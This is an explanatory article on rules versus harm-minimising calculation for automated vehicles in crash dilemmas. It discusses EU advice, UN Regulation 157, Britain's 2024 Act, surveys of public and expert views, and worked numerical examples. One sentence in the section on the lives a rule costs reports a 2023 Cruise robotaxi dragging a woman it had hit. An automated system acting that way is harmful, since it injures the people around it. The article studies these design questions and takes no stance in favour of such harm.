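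In 2020 the European Commission's expert group, whose members included Bonnefon, reported that an automated vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable if it results from how the vehicle distributes risk in all its driving, with the aims of improving safety and reducing inequality between kinds of road user. The group did not prescribe what the vehicle should do in a dilemma, and it recommended research into when automated vehicles may break a traffic rule. Its advice, which is not binding, fits a planner that minimises expected harm better than it fits a fixed rule.

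United Nations Regulation 157 does bind manufacturers in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a human remains available to take over, so it does not cover fully driverless taxis. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The second requirement is almost the same as the last rule of RSS. The regulation's original version allowed steering in an emergency manoeuvre, but the car had to stay within its lane markings.

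The regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a computer model of such a driver, which checks whether a car could stop if the one ahead braked hard, and brakes more firmly as the danger grows. Suryana and colleagues note that the UN's test situations, such as a car cutting in, are ethically simple because everybody benefits when the vehicle avoids the crash. The tests do not cover choices about whom to hit. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

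Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act contains no rule for dilemmas. This kind of standard applies to a vehicle's overall record, so a manufacturer could meet it with fixed rules, calculation or a mixture of both. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

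### Do people want the vehicle to stay in its lane?

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), the psychologist Björn Meder and colleagues studied what people want an automated vehicle to do when the odds of a collision are unknown. They ran two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, the vehicle could either stay in its lane and make an emergency stop or swerve. Either action might lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned the probability of each collision, while others learned only that the probabilities were unknown.

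Participants' choices and moral judgements changed considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but their answers varied less when they did not. Many treated staying in lane as a reasonable default, even where it did not minimise the expected loss. In the second experiment, participants judged the vehicle after it had hit someone. Hindsight and the bad outcome affected their opinion of staying in lane less than their opinion of swerving.

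This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the rule, since the public may more readily forgive a vehicle that hits someone while braking than one that hits someone while swerving. It is weaker evidence that the rule is right, because participants may have applied what driving instructors teach, or felt that a swerve makes the vehicle more responsible for its victim. They also responded to known odds, which suggests that many would drop the default if the vehicle had good information. Krügel and Uhl's participants, who knew how many people were in each car, likewise moved the vehicle away from the middle of its lane to protect the larger group.

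### A cyclist and a solid line

A rule that works in emergencies can be a nuisance the rest of the time. In a video that Suryana and colleagues showed to 18 experts, a rule against crossing solid double lines kept an automated vehicle behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, although the oncoming lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting.

Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said outright that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several argued that it should overtake, because a car following closely stresses the cyclist, and a queue behind it frustrates other drivers and may lead them to take risks. Others also cited safety, but expected the vehicle to stay behind to avoid a collision. One expert from Britain pointed out that the law there already allows drivers to cross a solid line to pass a very slow cyclist.

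The interviewers asked what the vehicle *would* do, and the experts volunteered their views on what it *should* do, so the count is not the result of a vote. The paper also describes one expert both as favouring overtaking and as an advocate of strict rule-following. The researchers recruited the first participants through their own professional networks, and those participants suggested others.

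The framework Suryana and colleagues derived allows exceptions to the law for the sake of comfort, efficiency or the environment, but only if safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, that condition would forbid nearly every exception, because driving in the oncoming lane always adds some risk.

A designer could make the exception precise by using stated assumptions, as RSS does, so the vehicle would not have to predict anyone's intentions. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and the cyclist at 6 m/s, and the vehicle must gain 30 metres to pass and pull back in. That takes five seconds, during which the vehicle covers 60 metres and an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 75. The rule could allow the vehicle to cross the line only if it can see at least 135 metres of empty road, plus a margin for faster traffic and side roads.

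*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a supervisory layer evaluates the planner's possible paths against the reasons of the people involved. The layer can respond to cases that no rule covers, but someone has to put those reasons into numbers, which requires much of the calculation that a fixed rule avoids.

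### The lives that a rule costs

Any fixed rule will sometimes produce a worse result than another available action. A vehicle that always brakes in a straight line will eventually hit five people when it could have hit a wall. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman and then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep to a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. If only lives matter, it is hard to see why a vehicle should let someone die to follow a rule.

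A consequentialist can reply that the vehicle cannot identify which cases are the exceptions. On Hare's account, people should choose their rules when they have time and good information, and follow them when they have neither. Whether following a rule saves lives depends on how often the vehicle would be wrong if it calculated instead.

In an invented example of 1,000 unavoidable crashes, swerving would save one life in each of 50 crashes and lose half a life on average in each of the other 950. A vehicle that always brakes straight saves none of those 50 lives. A vehicle that swerves only when it classifies a crash as one of the 50, and classifies 90% of both kinds correctly, saves 45 lives. But it also swerves wrongly in 95 crashes, which loses 47.5 lives, so it does slightly worse than the vehicle that always brakes. At 95% accuracy, it saves 47.5 lives and loses about 24, so always braking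 would then lead to more deaths.

The rule is therefore worth following only if the alternatives would save fewer lives, which could change as software improves. Nobody has published the real error rates for such decisions, so these numbers cannot establish whether today's vehicles should follow the rule. One compromise would be for a vehicle to swerve only when it was nearly certain. If it recognised 20 of the 50 exceptions and swerved wrongly in 10 of the other cases, it would save 20 lives and lose 5. That net gain of 15 lives is smaller than the 24 or so gained by the vehicle that is right 95% of the time, but better than never swerving.

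This reply leaves out how the rule affects everyone else. If vehicles always brake in their lane, people can learn what to expect and get out of the way. A manufacturer can also test one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than thousands of possible swerves. But a flaw in the rule would affect the whole fleet until the manufacturer corrected it.

Designers can write some exceptions into the rule without requiring the vehicle to compare numbers of lives. The most promising exceptions depend on information the vehicle has, such as whether anyone is aboard. An empty vehicle could brake in its lane unless it can steer into a solid, mapped barrier with nobody detected nearby and nowhere for a person to be hidden. Its sensors would have to cover the barrier and the ground in front of it, but the vehicle would not need to estimate how many people were on an oncoming bus.
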